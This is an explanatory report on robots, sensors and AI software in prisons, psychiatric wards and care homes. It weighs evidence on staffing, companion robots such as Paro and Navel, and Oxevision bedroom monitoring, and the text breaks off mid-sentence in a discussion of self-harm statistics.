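# Robots and AI systems in prisons, psychiatric wards and care homes: safety, dignity and human oversight

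## Which machines work or live in prisons, psychiatric wards and care homes?

Prisons, psychiatric hospitals and care homes have begun to use robots, sensors and artificial intelligence (AI) software for work that staff used to do alone, or that nobody had time to do. They include a half-tonne patrol vehicle, a talking figure in a knitted hat and programs that transcribe telephone calls. Managers most often cite staff shortages as the reason. Delinia Lewis, associate warden of a women's prison in California, is losing officers "at a record rate" and would like robots to hand out medicines, deliver meals to cells and search parcels for fentanyl, according to The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards*. In Germany, 115,000 care jobs are vacant, Worldcrunch reported.

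A custodial setting is a place that holds people by legal authority, such as a prison or a locked psychiatric ward. A care setting is a place where people live or stay because they need help, such as a care home or a hospital ward. A resident is a person who lives in a care home. A locked psychiatric ward is both a custodial and a care setting because it detains people and treats them.

### What the machines do

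Sorting these machines by task is more useful than sorting them by appearance. Those that patrol and intervene are still rare. In *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons*, Mujibah (2026) reported that the Singapore Prison Service planned a three-month trial, from October 2026, of a 510 kg robot that can pepper-spray fighting prisoners. In American prisons, robot guards remain a hope of people like Lewis.

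A monitoring system combines cameras or sensors with software that measures a person's state or movement and alerts staff. Oxevision, which hospitals in England have installed in psychiatric bedrooms, estimates pulse and breathing rate from camera images. Some jails in Colorado, Alabama and Arizona use wearable devices that track vital signs such as heart rate, to try to prevent deaths in custody.

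Other machines do physical work. Fraunhofer IPA's *Robotic service assistant serves drinks to residents* describes a mobile robot that spent a week in the common room of a care home in Mannheim. It carried up to 28 drinks or snacks, which residents ordered on its touch screen. Elsewhere, such robots carry medicines, meals and laundry, which saves staff long walks. Lifting machines help to turn people in bed, raise them to standing or move them into a wheelchair. Hug, made by the Japanese company Fuji, supports a person's upper body while lifting them from sitting to standing. HSZG's *Veranstaltungsbericht Robotik in der Pflege*, an event report from a German university of applied sciences, lists preventing back injuries among staff as one purpose of these aids.

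Companion robots are meant to comfort, entertain or converse. The best known is Paro, which is shaped like a seal. Most humanoid robots also belong in this group, although their arms suggest physical work. In *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults*, Cui, Li and colleagues reviewed 59 studies, of which 23 used the robot for social interaction, 15 for cognitive training and one for handing over objects.

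The last group is software that keeps records or calculates risks. Verus, which the company LeoTech has marketed since 2017, records prisoners' telephone calls, transcribes them and flags keywords for staff. The British Ministry of Justice has announced an "AI violence predictor" that draws on data such as a prisoner's age and past involvement in violence. In care work, nurses use such software to dictate their reports to a smartphone instead of typing them.

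Software of this kind has spread through American prisons much faster than robots have, although robots get more publicity. It is also harder for the people affected to notice than a patrol robot in the yard, because a prisoner on the telephone cannot see the transcript or learn which word in it caught an officer's attention.

### Who is in control

Vendors and newspapers apply the word "autonomous" to machines that differ widely in how much they do unaided. In remote operation, a person at a distance chooses the machine's actions, as with Robody, a telepresence robot that the German project *TELESKOOP* developed further for home nursing. In supervised autonomy, the machine performs part of a task by itself, such as steering around a chair, while a person watches and can approve, correct or stop it. A fully autonomous machine senses, selects an action and carries it out without anyone approving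 that particular action.

One machine can have different degrees of autonomy for different functions, and descriptions of it can be misleading about this. The caption under a press photograph describes the Singapore robot as a machine that "patrols prison grounds and detects fights", but the prison service told the same newspaper that the robot cannot yet detect a situation and act on it. Its AI recognises humans and helps it move around obstacles. When it sprayed two officers with water in a demonstration, an operator was controlling it remotely.

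There are good reasons to keep a person in charge of the most serious step, the use of force. Software can pick out a human shape fairly reliably, but telling a fight from horseplay, or from one prisoner trying to pull two others apart, depends on context, and a mistake harms somebody who cannot get out of the way. Unlike a robot's bad route around a table, force also requires somebody to explain afterwards why it was necessary and why less would not have been enough.

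Nurses who work with Navel, a German companion robot, keep asking its maker, Navel Robotics, when it will be able to approach people on its own. The company's founder, Claude Toussaint, told Worldcrunch that to move around, the robot would have to decide whom to approach, how to speak to them and when to stop talking. People make these judgements without noticing. The company had put the function on hold.

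Software often runs closer to full autonomy than any robot in these buildings. A monitoring system repeatedly classifies a bedroom as uneventful through the night, and nobody reviews the classifications individually. Other software calculates a risk score before an officer sees it. Staff may decide how to respond to an alert or a score, but they play no part in producing it, and they may never learn that the system failed to send an alert when it should have.

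### What sets these institutions apart

Most of these machines would be harmless in a hotel lobby, because a guest who dislikes one can leave. Prisoners and legally detained patients cannot leave, and many care home residents could not in practice, whatever their legal position. *What kind of home is your care home?* (Ettelt, Williams and colleagues, 2020) cites figures showing that about 350,000 older people live in care homes in England, generally for the last months or few years of their lives, and that about 70 per cent of people in care homes have dementia or severe memory problems.

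These people also depend on staff for food, medicine, washing or an unlocked door. Refusing a machine can therefore feel like refusing the person who brought it, whose help they will still need the next day. Staff also work in their bedrooms. Ettelt and colleagues treat staff entering bedrooms and bathrooms without asking as a leading mark of institutional life. A sensor on the bedroom wall makes that intrusion continuous.

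Someone who objects to a machine usually has to complain first to the staff who use it or the manager who bought it. A prisoner can reach inspectors and ombudsmen only by letter, visit or telephone, and a person with advanced dementia needs somebody else to notice that anything is wrong. Where a prison monitors calls, a complaint made by telephone may pass through the monitoring system. Lawsuits in several American states have accused Securus, a prison telephone company, of recording privileged calls between prisoners and their lawyers. The company settled some of the suits and denied that it recorded protected calls on purpose.

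In *Asylums*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1961) called such places total institutions, where many people in a similar position live and work, cut off from wider society for a long time, and lead "an enclosed, formally administered round of life". People ordinarily sleep, play and work in different places and under different authorities, but in a total institution they do all three in one place under one authority, alongside others whom staff treat alike, and on a timetable that officials impose. A small staff supervises a large managed group, and each side tends to see the other through hostile stereotypes. The staff also know more than the people they manage, including about those people themselves, and a camera that logs how someone slept widens that gap a little. *Self-managed programmes in homeless care as (reinvented) institutions* connects Goffman's point about this gap with compliance.

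Goffman's concept of the total institution does not describe a good care home well. *Social Innovation Toward a Meaningful Everyday Life for Nursing Home Residents* (Slettebø, Skaar and Brodtkorb, 2021) reported on 320 hours of observation in two Norwegian homes, where kindergarten children came singing through the corridors and a cleaner handed round shrimp that her husband had caught that morning. Both homes held a certificate for this kind of openness, and the observers stayed out of private rooms, so the study is better evidence of what is possible than of what is usual. Goffman thought routine was depersonalising, but relatives in the Danish dementia home described in *The balancing act of dementia care* valued it. Psychiatric wards have also changed, and the review *Understanding psychiatric institutionalization* cites research that found modern wards were better described as "permeable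 institutions" than as sealed ones.

Goffman's concept of the total institution is still useful, though. *'After mealtime is before mealtime'* describes two Austrian nursing homes where staff supervised every meal, and where social control and residents' striving for autonomy were evident throughout mealtimes. The 24 English managers whom Ettelt and colleagues interviewed used the word "institution" for the kind of home they did not want to run, and some preferred to compare their homes to a family or a hotel. The managers were describing an ambition, and their residents might have described the homes differently. The concept probably works best as a scale on which a given home or ward can move, and a machine can push it in either direction. A bedroom sensor might allow staff to stop opening the door every hour at night, but it might also mean that a resident is observed all the time.

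Goffman put the three settings in separate groups. He placed homes for the aged among institutions for people "felt to be both incapable and harmless". He grouped mental hospitals with places for people thought to be unable to look after themselves and an unintended threat to others. He grouped prisons with places that protect the community from deliberate danger, where the inmates' welfare is "not the immediate issue". His wording is dated, but the settings still differ in purpose, and that difference determines what anyone who wants to use a machine there has to justify.

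A prison exists for punishment and security, so a patrol robot should make the prison safer while staying within the limits on what a punishment may include. A psychiatric ward may treat some patients against their will, and the justification is their health or somebody's safety. A monitoring system that keeps patients alive but makes them more frightened and less willing to accept treatment works partly against the reason for detaining them. A care home is where somebody lives, and residents often pay for it themselves. At ten of the 24 English homes, managers said that all or most residents funded their own care. The natural starting point in a care home is therefore whether the resident wants the machine in her room. Because the settings have such different purposes, results from one are a poor guide to another, and a fall in assaults in a prison yard would be of almost no use to a care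 home manager.

### Worker or resident: Emma and Oskar

Most of these machines work in the plain sense that they do a task for the staff and then return to the corridor or the charging dock. The sensible questions about them are how well they do the task and at what cost. Others stay in the living space, have a name and become part of the day, and people start to describe them as living there. Worldcrunch wrote that one Navel robot, in a German facility for people with disabilities, "lives in a group home". Such words describe where the machine is and how people talk about it, without giving it the standing of a person.

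Evangelische Heimstiftung, a large non-profit provider in south-west Germany, has described its Navel robots as both living and working in its care homes. It began to use two of them in late 2023, Emma at a home in Albershausen and Oskar at one in Mannheim. Each is 72 cm tall, with large three-dimensional eyes and a face modelled loosely on cartoon characters, and uses a language model to hold conversations. On its English web page, the provider announced that the second robot "will soon move into" the Mannheim home. Its press release *KI im Pflegeheim* (2024) reported that staff there had named the robot Oskar and welcomed it as a new colleague.

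In *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026), a case study from the International Federation of Robotics, a member of the activity staff took the robot to a resident's room, or to a group of up to five people, at least two or three times a week for 10 to 30 minutes. Staff started every session and stayed throughout, and residents could stop whenever they liked. Many enjoyed the jokes and talking about their own past. Most understood that the robot was an object, but some became fond of it, and one said, "I have grown attached to him." *Emma the Social Robot* (2026), by the photographer Hornickel, portrays Waltraud, a resident in Albershausen who was sceptical at first but came to feel a connection with Emma. She still insisted that human contact is always preferable.

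The robot was less successful at helping staff. Evangelische Heimstiftung's *Viel Freude bei Bewohnern, hohe Erwartungen bei Mitarbeitenden* (2025) reports that it could not move about the home on its own and needed someone beside it, so staff often spent extra time on it, and the provider measured no reduction in workload. The paper makes a stronger claim about residents' enjoyment, but this calls for some caution. The provider's own institute ran the study through interviews, observation, video recordings and staff questionnaires, and the methods it lists include no comparison group. In every session, a member of staff also sat with the resident for up to half an hour, so it is unclear how much of the good mood came from the robot and how much from the company.

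The provider kept both robots in place partly to see which effects last after the novelty wears off. Few researchers have been able to study this for long enough to judge a robot that is meant to be part of the household. Among the studies reviewed by Cui and colleagues, 55 gave a duration. Of these, 30 lasted a week or less and only four ran beyond 24 weeks.

A robot that stays in a home also collects information about the people there. Evangelische Heimstiftung states that its robots analyse camera images on the device, delete them immediately and convert speech to text. Navel builds a profile of each person it talks to, including their hobbies, wishes and worries. Carers at other homes have told the manufacturer that residents open up more to the robot than to them, and have asked to know what it hears. So far, carers can see whose data the robot holds but not the content. Once, when a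 passing nurse whispered that she was going home, the robot interrupted its conversation with a resident to talk about her leaving.

By March 2026 the manufacturer had supplied 100 of these robots, according to heise online's *Soon 100 social robots from Navel Robotics in use*. They still usually need supervision. The newer software can map a building, and the company hopes the robot will one day move between rooms by itself and fetch residents for lunch. That might finally save the staff some time, but it would also mean the robot goes to residents' bedroom doors unaccompanied.

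## Do robots improve care and working conditions in care homes?

Evangelische Heimstiftung measured no reduction in workload from Emma and Oskar, but two robots in two German homes are too few to support general conclusions. Most of the statistical evidence comes from Japan, where care homes have bought many robots, often with public money. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites official projections of a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. In 2017 Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, compared with an average minimum wage of 902 yen. Of those who had left the work, 14.3% gave lower back pain as a reason.

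Japanese officials use the word "robot" broadly. The trade ministry defines a robot as a machine that senses information, makes decisions from it and responds physically, but the official categories also include bed pads and video devices that alert staff when a resident gets up or falls. In 2017, 26% of the 857 homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied had at least one robot. Monitoring devices were the most common type, in 14.9% of homes, followed by lifting aids in 7.7%. Only 2.8% of homes had a robot for communication. Findings about "robots" in Japanese care homes are therefore largely about monitoring systems and apply only loosely to robots with faces.

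### Homes that bought robots

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) surveyed the same nursing homes in early 2020 and early 2022 about staff, quality of care, management and robots. Their study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, appeared in *Labour Economics* in January 2025. According to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes*, 265 homes answered both surveys.

The economists sorted the robots into three types. Monitoring and communication robots include bed sensors and equipment that lets residents talk to staff or relatives. Transfer robots are lifting machines, some of which carers wear. Mobility robots help residents move around, use the toilet or bathe.

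Homes with more robots had slightly more staff. The economists reported in a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, that having 10% more robots was associated with having 0.24% more employees and about 0.3% more carers. The association was strongest for monitoring robots. The average home had 7.7 of these in 2020, and doubling the number was associated with 3% more caregiving staff, or about 1.2 people. Fewer employees quit as homes added robots. This held mainly for non-regular workers, who have flexible and often part-time contracts with fewer benefits.

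Residents seemed to do better as well. Homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, restrained residents less and had fewer pressure ulcers, which are wounds caused by lying too long in one position. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a commentary from an American technology policy think tank, reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers and 7% fewer falls at night. Sensors may explain the lower use of restraint, because staff who are alerted when a resident leaves her bed have less reason to keep her in it by force. Better staff retention may also help prevent ulcers, since carers who stay know which residents need turning.

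Mobility robots, by contrast, were associated with more falls. The economists suggest that frail residents can have problems when they use unfamiliar technology to move about more. The number of falls does not show whether residents also walked further or thought the risk worth taking. But a fall can leave an old person unable to walk, so a home that buys a mobility robot should count falls from the first day. It should also count them separately for each type of machine, because in a home with both bed sensors and walking aids, the effect of one could hide the effect of the other.

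None of this establishes that robots caused the improvements. The economists call their results correlational, although ITIF's statement that productivity and revenue rose by 2% "after" homes adopted robots suggests cause and effect. For example, a home might have bought sensors, used less restraint and lost fewer staff because it hired a better manager in 2021. The two surveys were also conducted before and after the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the homes supplied their own figures on restraint and ulcers.

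### Subsidies as a natural experiment

Eggleston and colleagues used data from 2017 to try to estimate the causal effect of robots. Their study appeared in *Health Affairs Review* in August 2026, more than five years after the first working paper. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. Homes with robots employed more care workers on average (48 against 40), more often had a personnel manager (68% against 58%) and more often said they were trying to improve wages to keep staff (59% against 45%).

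The economists therefore used subsidies as an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes some homes towards buying a robot but has no other connection with the outcome, in this case staffing. From 2015, some of Japan's 47 prefectures, or regional governments, began to pay part of the price of care robots, typically half, up to 100,000 yen (about 1,000 US dollars) per robot. Each prefecture usually planned to subsidise a set number of robots a year and served applicants in order. The number planned for 2017 ranged from zero to 1.16 robots for every home in the prefecture, with an average of 0.21.

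The calculation has two stages. In the first, the economists estimated how far the plans predicted ownership. One additional planned robot per home raised the probability that a home had a robot by about 43 percentage points, so the average plan of 0.21 robots raised it by about nine. In the second stage they compared staffing using only the differences in ownership that the plans predicted, and set aside differences that came from, say, an energetic manager. With a single instrument this amounts to a division:

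effect of robots on staffing = effect of the plans on staffing ÷ effect of the plans on ownership

The result for care workers was 0.278, or about 28% more workers. Multiplying 0.278 by 0.428 gives 0.119, so one additional planned robot per home went with roughly 12% more care workers. Dividing by 0.428 scales this up to about 28%, because the plans led only some homes to buy robots. The division also scales up errors, so if ambitious plans coincided with 4% more care workers for an unrelated reason, it would produce a false robot effect of about 9%.

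*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, working-paper version, May 2026) gives both kinds of estimate. "Not significant" means chance could easily explain the difference.

| Outcome in homes with robots | Ordinary comparison | Using the subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 4% more (not significant) | 28% more |
| Nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
| All employees | 6% more (borderline) | 26% more |
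| Care workers on regular contracts | 3% more (not significant) | 8% fewer (not significant) |
| Care workers on non-regular contracts | 8% more (not significant) | About double |
| Manager sees keeping staff as a problem | 2 points less likely (not significant) | 26 points less likely |

All the growth was in non-regular jobs. The survey counted workers rather than hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two half-time carers would appear to have grown. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing may be neutral. The size of the estimate is also hard to believe. They describe the number of non-regular care workers as roughly doubling, but a coefficient of 1.06 on a logarithmic scale means it nearly tripled. Buying bed sensors is unlikely to lead a home to hire that many people, so the link between subsidies and staffing may reflect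 something besides robots.

The result on staff retention relates more directly to working conditions, but it is imprecise. About a third of all homes described retention as a problem. The estimated reduction in that share is 26 percentage points, but the margin of error puts it anywhere from about 2 to 50 points. The economists found no significant effect on the actual turnover of care workers.

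#### What could break the inference

The method fails if the robot plans and staffing have a common cause. The local labour market could be one, since a prefecture desperate for carers might also subsidise more robots. Eggleston and colleagues found no noticeable difference in labour-market conditions between prefectures with and without subsidies. They also controlled for unemployment, the minimum wage, job openings, the expected elderly population in 2040 and what managers of other homes in the same locality thought about shortages. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures had subsidies, which fits the economists' view that prefectures differed mainly in how soon they acted. These checks make a common cause less likely, but with only 47 prefectures a real difference can easily go undetected.

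The way officials draw up the plans is a bigger worry. According to the appendix to the working paper, municipalities first ask care homes whether they intend to adopt robots, then send the figures to the prefecture, which submits a plan to the central government. The planned number therefore partly reflects what the homes already wanted. If many homes in one prefecture were modernising, and wanted both sensors and more part-time staff, the plan would predict both even if the sensors led to no hiring. The economists control for the number of residents, their care needs and the home's other equipment, but these would not fully capture a home's intention to expand.

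Robot subsidies come out of a larger fund, from which prefectures also pay for recruiting care workers and improving buildings. A prefecture that was generous with robots might have been generous with recruitment too, so differences in staffing could be partly due to recruitment spending rather than robots. The economists control for whether a prefecture offered these other subsidies, but that would miss important differences if the amounts varied widely.

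They also could not repeat the analysis for other years. Too few prefectures offered subsidies in 2016, and by 2018 so many did that the regional differences were too small to use. The result therefore rests on one year's survey and applies to homes that a grant of about 1,000 dollars could persuade to adopt robots.

In the published paper, the economists describe their strategy as one that suggests causal effects, and they call for further work. Stanford University's news article about the study, *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage*, is less cautious and says the researchers could "confidently isolate" the causal effects.

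In an earlier version, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) estimated that robots reduced the monthly pay of regular nurses by about 22%. They thought that monitoring robots might have reduced the number of night shifts nurses worked, and therefore their night-shift pay. The main text of the May 2026 version omits the estimate, though its appendix still refers to lower wages for nurses. If nurses lost pay because they worked fewer nights, some will have welcomed the change, while others will have struggled to pay their rent. Without data on hours, nobody can tell whether the nurses were better off.

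### One care home, three robots

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a single Japanese care home, as he explained in *Relatives and Robots*, an interview for AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing. He first watched how staff worked without robots. Then he followed the introduction of the lifting machine Hug, the robotic seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper, and saw what happened after they were gone. Wright calls the attempt to introduce them a failure.

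In *Robots Won't Save Japan*, his book about the research, Wright reported that 86% of the home's staff complained of back pain, and that a resident who could not stand had to be lifted eight times a day. But carers gave up on Hug within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper was supposed to lead exercise sessions, but residents joined in only when a carer stood next to it, copied its movements and repeated its instructions. Residents and staff liked Paro better, although carers had to watch it when residents handled it.

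Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright: "The care robots themselves required care." Staff had to start the robots up, move them, watch them in use, clean and maintain them, put them away, and repeatedly explain them to residents. Each task took time from a shift that was already too short. Eggleston and colleagues accept the general point, citing reviews which found that robots can create new work, including dealing with technical problems, maintenance and helping residents to interact with the machine.

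The statistics and the ethnography conflict less than they appear to, partly because they concern different machines. The results of the Japanese surveys come mainly from monitoring devices such as bed sensors, which stay in place and don't have to be fetched or explained at every use. Wright studied machines that staff had to fetch. In 2017 only 3.3% of the surveyed homes had a non-wearable lifting robot, so the averages for all robots are almost no evidence about Hug, and even less about Pepper.

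The surveys also record whether a home owns a robot, even if it is never used. When Japan's health ministry asked about lifting robots, equal numbers of the homes that had them used them often and infrequently. A statistical study that combines the two groups will understate what a well-used robot can do and miss the wasted effort in homes that gave up on theirs.

More staff does not necessarily mean less work, either. If machines create tasks, as Wright describes, managers may need to hire more part-timers to do them. The retention figures count against this explanation, because people seldom stay longer in a job that has become more tiresome. But they come from managers, who may see the machines differently from the people who use them. In January 2020 Eggleston and colleagues asked more than 700 managers about robots, and 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress.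 In a government survey of workers who had used such robots, 42% said the robots reduced the psychological burden. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap is only weak evidence that managers see the robots more favourably than workers do.

There is some disagreement about lifting machines. Nearly 88% of the managers thought that non-wearable lifting robots reduce physical strain, but the carers Wright observed stopped using theirs. A government pilot in 40 homes suggests how both could be right. Carers found that these machines took time to use but made lifting safer and improved communication with the resident. A carer who has to get six people up before breakfast may lift them by hand because it is quicker, even though it hurts her back. Buying the machine without adding time to the shift would then do little to prevent back injuries.

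Wright has also argued that robots may make it easier for Japanese care homes to employ migrant carers, by helping them across language and cultural barriers, but may also make care work more precarious and less valued. The subsidy study partly tests this. Homes with robots employed foreign workers more often (21% against 14%), but when the economists used the subsidies to estimate the effect of robots, it was close to zero, with a wide margin of error. The growth in flexible contracts fits Wright's concern about precarious work better. In the 2017 survey, however, more than 60% of the non-regular nurses and carers in long-stay homes said they did not want a regular job.

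### Companion robots in controlled trials

Companion robots are meant to change how residents feel. Staffing figures measure very little of that, so these robots need a different test. In the best-known trial, published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues studied 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned whole homes to one of three groups, a design called a cluster trial, because residents of the same home would have seen and handled each other's robots. The first group had a working Paro, a robotic seal, for 15 minutes three times a week for ten weeks, without anyone leading the session. The second group had a Paro with its robotic functions switched off, on the same timetable, and the third received usual care.

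The trial is informative because it included a switched-off Paro. A resident who brightens when someone brings her a seal may be responding to its movements and sounds, or equally to soft fur, a new object or a visitor. Comparison with usual care cannot separate these effects. The switched-off seal had the same fur, weight and face, and arrived just as often, so any difference between its effects and those of the working Paro must come from the robotics. The study of Emma and Oskar had no such comparison.

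In video recordings, residents given a working Paro, a robotic seal, looked at it and talked to it more than residents given a switched-off one. They also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents receiving usual care, but the working seal had no advantage over the switched-off one on either measure. On a standard questionnaire about agitation, the three groups did not differ. On this evidence, a manager who wants calmer residents has little reason to pay several thousand dollars for the robot before trying a good soft toy. The case for the robot is stronger if the aim is to get a withdrawn person to talk for a few minutes.

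Paro cannot hold a conversation, so these results do not carry over to a robot with a language model, but the same kind of comparison would still apply. A fair test would compare a talking robot with the same machine playing recorded music, and perhaps also with a volunteer who visits for the same length of time. It would be harder for the robot to do better than the volunteer, and that is the comparison most relatives would want to see.

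Such trials of humanoid robots are scarce. Cui and colleagues searched eight databases for studies published up to April 2025 and included 59, of which four were randomised trials. All four came from East Asia, and only one was published after 2020. One of the four took place in a long-term care facility. The others took place in private homes, in the community and at a university, where participants were probably more independent than most care home residents. Of the 59 studies, 34 had 25 participants or fewer.

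Cui and colleagues list the single trial in long-term care among the studies that found no significant long-term improvement in outcomes such as core dementia symptoms, depression or quality of life. Adverse psychological reactions led to withdrawal from the trial. Residents with agitation or psychotic symptoms were more willing to engage with the robot than those with depression or apathy, and poor hearing and lack of sleep made the interaction worse. Companion robots are most often bought for quiet, withdrawn residents, but if other trials find the same pattern, these residents may be among the hardest to engage.

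The weaker studies had more positive results. Many reported better mood, more social interaction and good acceptance by older people. They also reported faults that are more serious in a care home than in a laboratory, including medication errors, false weather alerts and a robot that switched itself on at night. Some studies suggested that robots reduced carers' workload, but in another, carers had more to do because they had to help residents with the technology. Cui and colleagues conclude that the field needs larger and longer randomised trials, which is hard to dispute given how short most of the studies were.

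UC Davis Health's *UC Davis launches first long-term U.S. study led by nurses* describes a longer study, a year of research on the humanoid companion robot Abi. Andromeda Robotics designed Abi to converse in up to 90 languages, recognise people over time, play simple games and sing. Researchers from the university's nursing school visit a dementia unit in Carmichael, California, every week. They will follow up to 25 residents and talk to staff and families. Roschelle Fritz, who leads the study, wants to know what happens "after the novelty fades", including how staff routines change and what ethical questions come up.

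The study is non-interventional, meaning the researchers observe ordinary care and do not decide who gets the robot. It will have no comparison like the switched-off Paro. If residents are more cheerful in month ten, the cause might be Abi, a new activities coordinator or the extra attention from visiting researchers. Dementia also gets worse over a year, so residents could decline even if the robot helped them. A study like this is, however, well suited to catching slow changes that a ten-week trial misses, such as residents losing interest or staff no longer fetching the robot.

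UC Davis Health has published the design and a description of the first day, but no results. That day, residents swayed, tapped their feet and joined in when Abi sang "You Are My Sunshine". Most people who have worked in a dementia unit have seen residents respond this way to a familiar song without a robot.

### Loneliness and time with staff

Researchers have best measured the outcomes that are easiest to observe. They can video a session to see whether a resident looks at the robot, speaks or smiles, and have two people score the recording to check each other. They can count employees well enough with surveys. They can also count falls, pressure ulcers and uses of restraint if homes record them honestly and in the same way before and after buying a robot.

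It is unclear whether companion robots reduce loneliness over months, although this is the problem their makers most often promise to relieve. Cui and colleagues cite four studies that linked humanoid robots with less loneliness. Two used qualitative methods such as interviews, one was a survey at a single point in time, and one compared people before and after using a robot. None was a randomised trial, and only the before-and-after study took place in a long-term care facility. People also tend to tell a friendly researcher that they enjoyed the visit, and those with advanced dementia may be unable to say how lonely they have felt over the past month. A convincing study would need repeated measurements over at least six months, a comparison group, and a way to include residents who cannot fill in a questionnaire.

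Time with staff is even less well documented. Lee and colleagues argue that robots free carers for "human touch" tasks, citing the shares of particular tasks that robots perform. But these shares don't measure how much time carers spend with residents. If a lifting machine takes over part of the lifting, the carer might sit and talk with the resident or go straight to the next room, and the share would be the same in both cases. The survey behind the subsidy study did not record hours worked.

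In the Japanese government survey, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced the number of visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits are a relief for residents who wake whenever the door opens, but for others the night round may be the only time anyone speaks to them between supper and breakfast. A home could check how the robots affect each resident's contact with staff by recording, for a few weeks before and after installing them, how often staff enter each room, how long they stay and whether they talk to the resident.

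## Does camera and sensor monitoring keep psychiatric patients safe?

Nurses on psychiatric wards check bedrooms at night to make sure that patients are alive and have not harmed themselves, which is a different purpose from night visits in care homes. On psychiatric intensive care wards, they may check every 15 minutes. Replacing some of these checks with a camera could help patients sleep better, but it could also remove a check that would have saved someone's life.

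Most of the research on this question concerns one English product, Oxevision. Its manufacturer, LIO, was founded in 2012 as Oxehealth and grew out of the University of Oxford. *Is it safe?*, an investigation by the newsletter Democracy for Sale, reported that the company's accounts for 2023 showed agreements with 25 mental health trusts, the public bodies that run NHS psychiatric hospitals in England.

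### How Oxevision works

A unit on the bedroom wall contains an infrared-sensitive camera and two infrared lamps, so it also works in the dark. Software estimates the patient's pulse and breathing rate from the images, and can detect breathing under a duvet. Such systems generally detect breathing from chest movement, and pulse from slight changes in the skin with each heartbeat.

To take a reading, a nurse opens the video view of the room on a tablet or a monitor in the nurses' station and sees up to 15 seconds of clear video. Oxford Health's patient leaflet, *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room*, says that staff who cannot get the information in that time must go to the room. They may not open the view more than twice in a row.

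The software also tracks where the patient is and for how long. It alerts staff if the patient spends a long time in the bathroom or near the door, if somebody else enters the room, or if the patient leaves the room at night. Staff who respond to an alert see 15 seconds of blurred video. The camera is in the bedroom, so a bathroom alert can only show that somebody has been out of view for too long, and staff have to go and look to find out why.

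The camera records continuously while it is on. At Oxford Health, the clear video stays on site for 24 hours before deletion, and authorised people may watch it only to investigate serious safety concerns. The company's founder, Lionel Tarassenko, stresses that staff see video only intermittently, while *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech* (Williamson, 2026) describes a camera that records patients in their bedrooms around the clock. Both descriptions are accurate. When a lawyer at a public inquiry asked Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she replied, "Possibly, yes," according to Hits Radio Essex's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

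Trusts use Oxevision in different ways. Oxford Health tells patients that staff can make their hourly safety checks either in person or by camera. At North East London NHS Foundation Trust, the written procedure described Oxevision as a "safety net" between the required checks, which staff still had to make as usual, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026). Monitoring between checks adds to ordinary care, but when a camera check replaces a visit, its safety depends partly on what a nurse would have noticed in the room.

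### Sleep, vital signs and faster help

The most straightforward benefit is better sleep, because nurses can make frequent night checks without opening patients' doors. In *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on surveillance in psychiatric wards. One study, a cost model of intensive care, assumed almost 29 checks per patient each night, at 23 seconds each. Another, by Barrera and colleagues, tested whether nurses on an acute men's ward could safely make these checks from their office. The study covered 17,299 observations over about 755 patient-nights, or roughly 23 per patient per night.

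Staff on a six-bed intensive care ward in Staffordshire thought their patients slept better once nurses no longer had to enter their rooms every 15 minutes, according to a pilot review in North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2025). The trust acknowledged having little information from patients. Some patients may sleep worse. Sophina, a former patient, told Democracy for Sale that the camera above her bed kept her in "a constant state of hypervigilance" and left her too scared to sleep properly.

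The physical health argument for monitoring is strongest in seclusion, where staff confine a patient alone, usually because of a risk of violence. A nurse may need to check that a recently sedated patient is breathing normally when it isn't safe to approach him. Clark and colleagues tried Oxevision in the seclusion room of a women's intensive care ward in London. Staff expected it to help them obtain vital signs. Most of the 12 patients in a focus group held before the trial were also positive, although one feared that the camera would give off harmful rays and another that it would control her.

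Faster help is the benefit that would save lives, but it is much harder to demonstrate. The Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health patients in Essex between 2000 and 2023, asked two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, to assess 45 papers on the system. Several of the studies they discussed came from one trust, Coventry and Warwickshire.

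A before-and-after study by Wright and Singh covered two dementia wards. Patients had fewer falls at night, and fewer went to an emergency department, in the 22 months after camera installation than in the 12 months before. A later cost model estimated that falls dropped by 48%, with a margin of error from 16% to 88%. Hours of one-to-one observation fell by 71%, but observation policy also changed during the study, so nobody can say how much of that drop was due to the camera. As with the surveys of Japanese care homes, some other change could explain the results of any before-and-after comparison.

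Ndebele and colleagues compared the year before cameras were installed in bedrooms on one men's intensive care ward with the year after, using incidents involving 31 patients. They reported fewer assaults overall and fewer injections of sedatives after assaults. The drop in bedroom assaults could easily have been due to chance. This slightly weakens the case that the cameras prevented assaults, although patients who have calmer nights might also be calmer during the day.

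#### How 22% became 44%

Another study by Ndebele and colleagues reported a 44% reduction in self-harm in bedrooms, the most striking figure in favour of Oxevision. The study compared two wards that had the system with two that did not. Including control wards is better than a simple before-and-after design, but the 44% figure depends heavily on what happened in those wards.

On the wards with Oxevision, self-harm fell by 22%, and the margin of error was wide enough to include an increase. On the control wards, self-harm rose. The researchers divided one change by the other:

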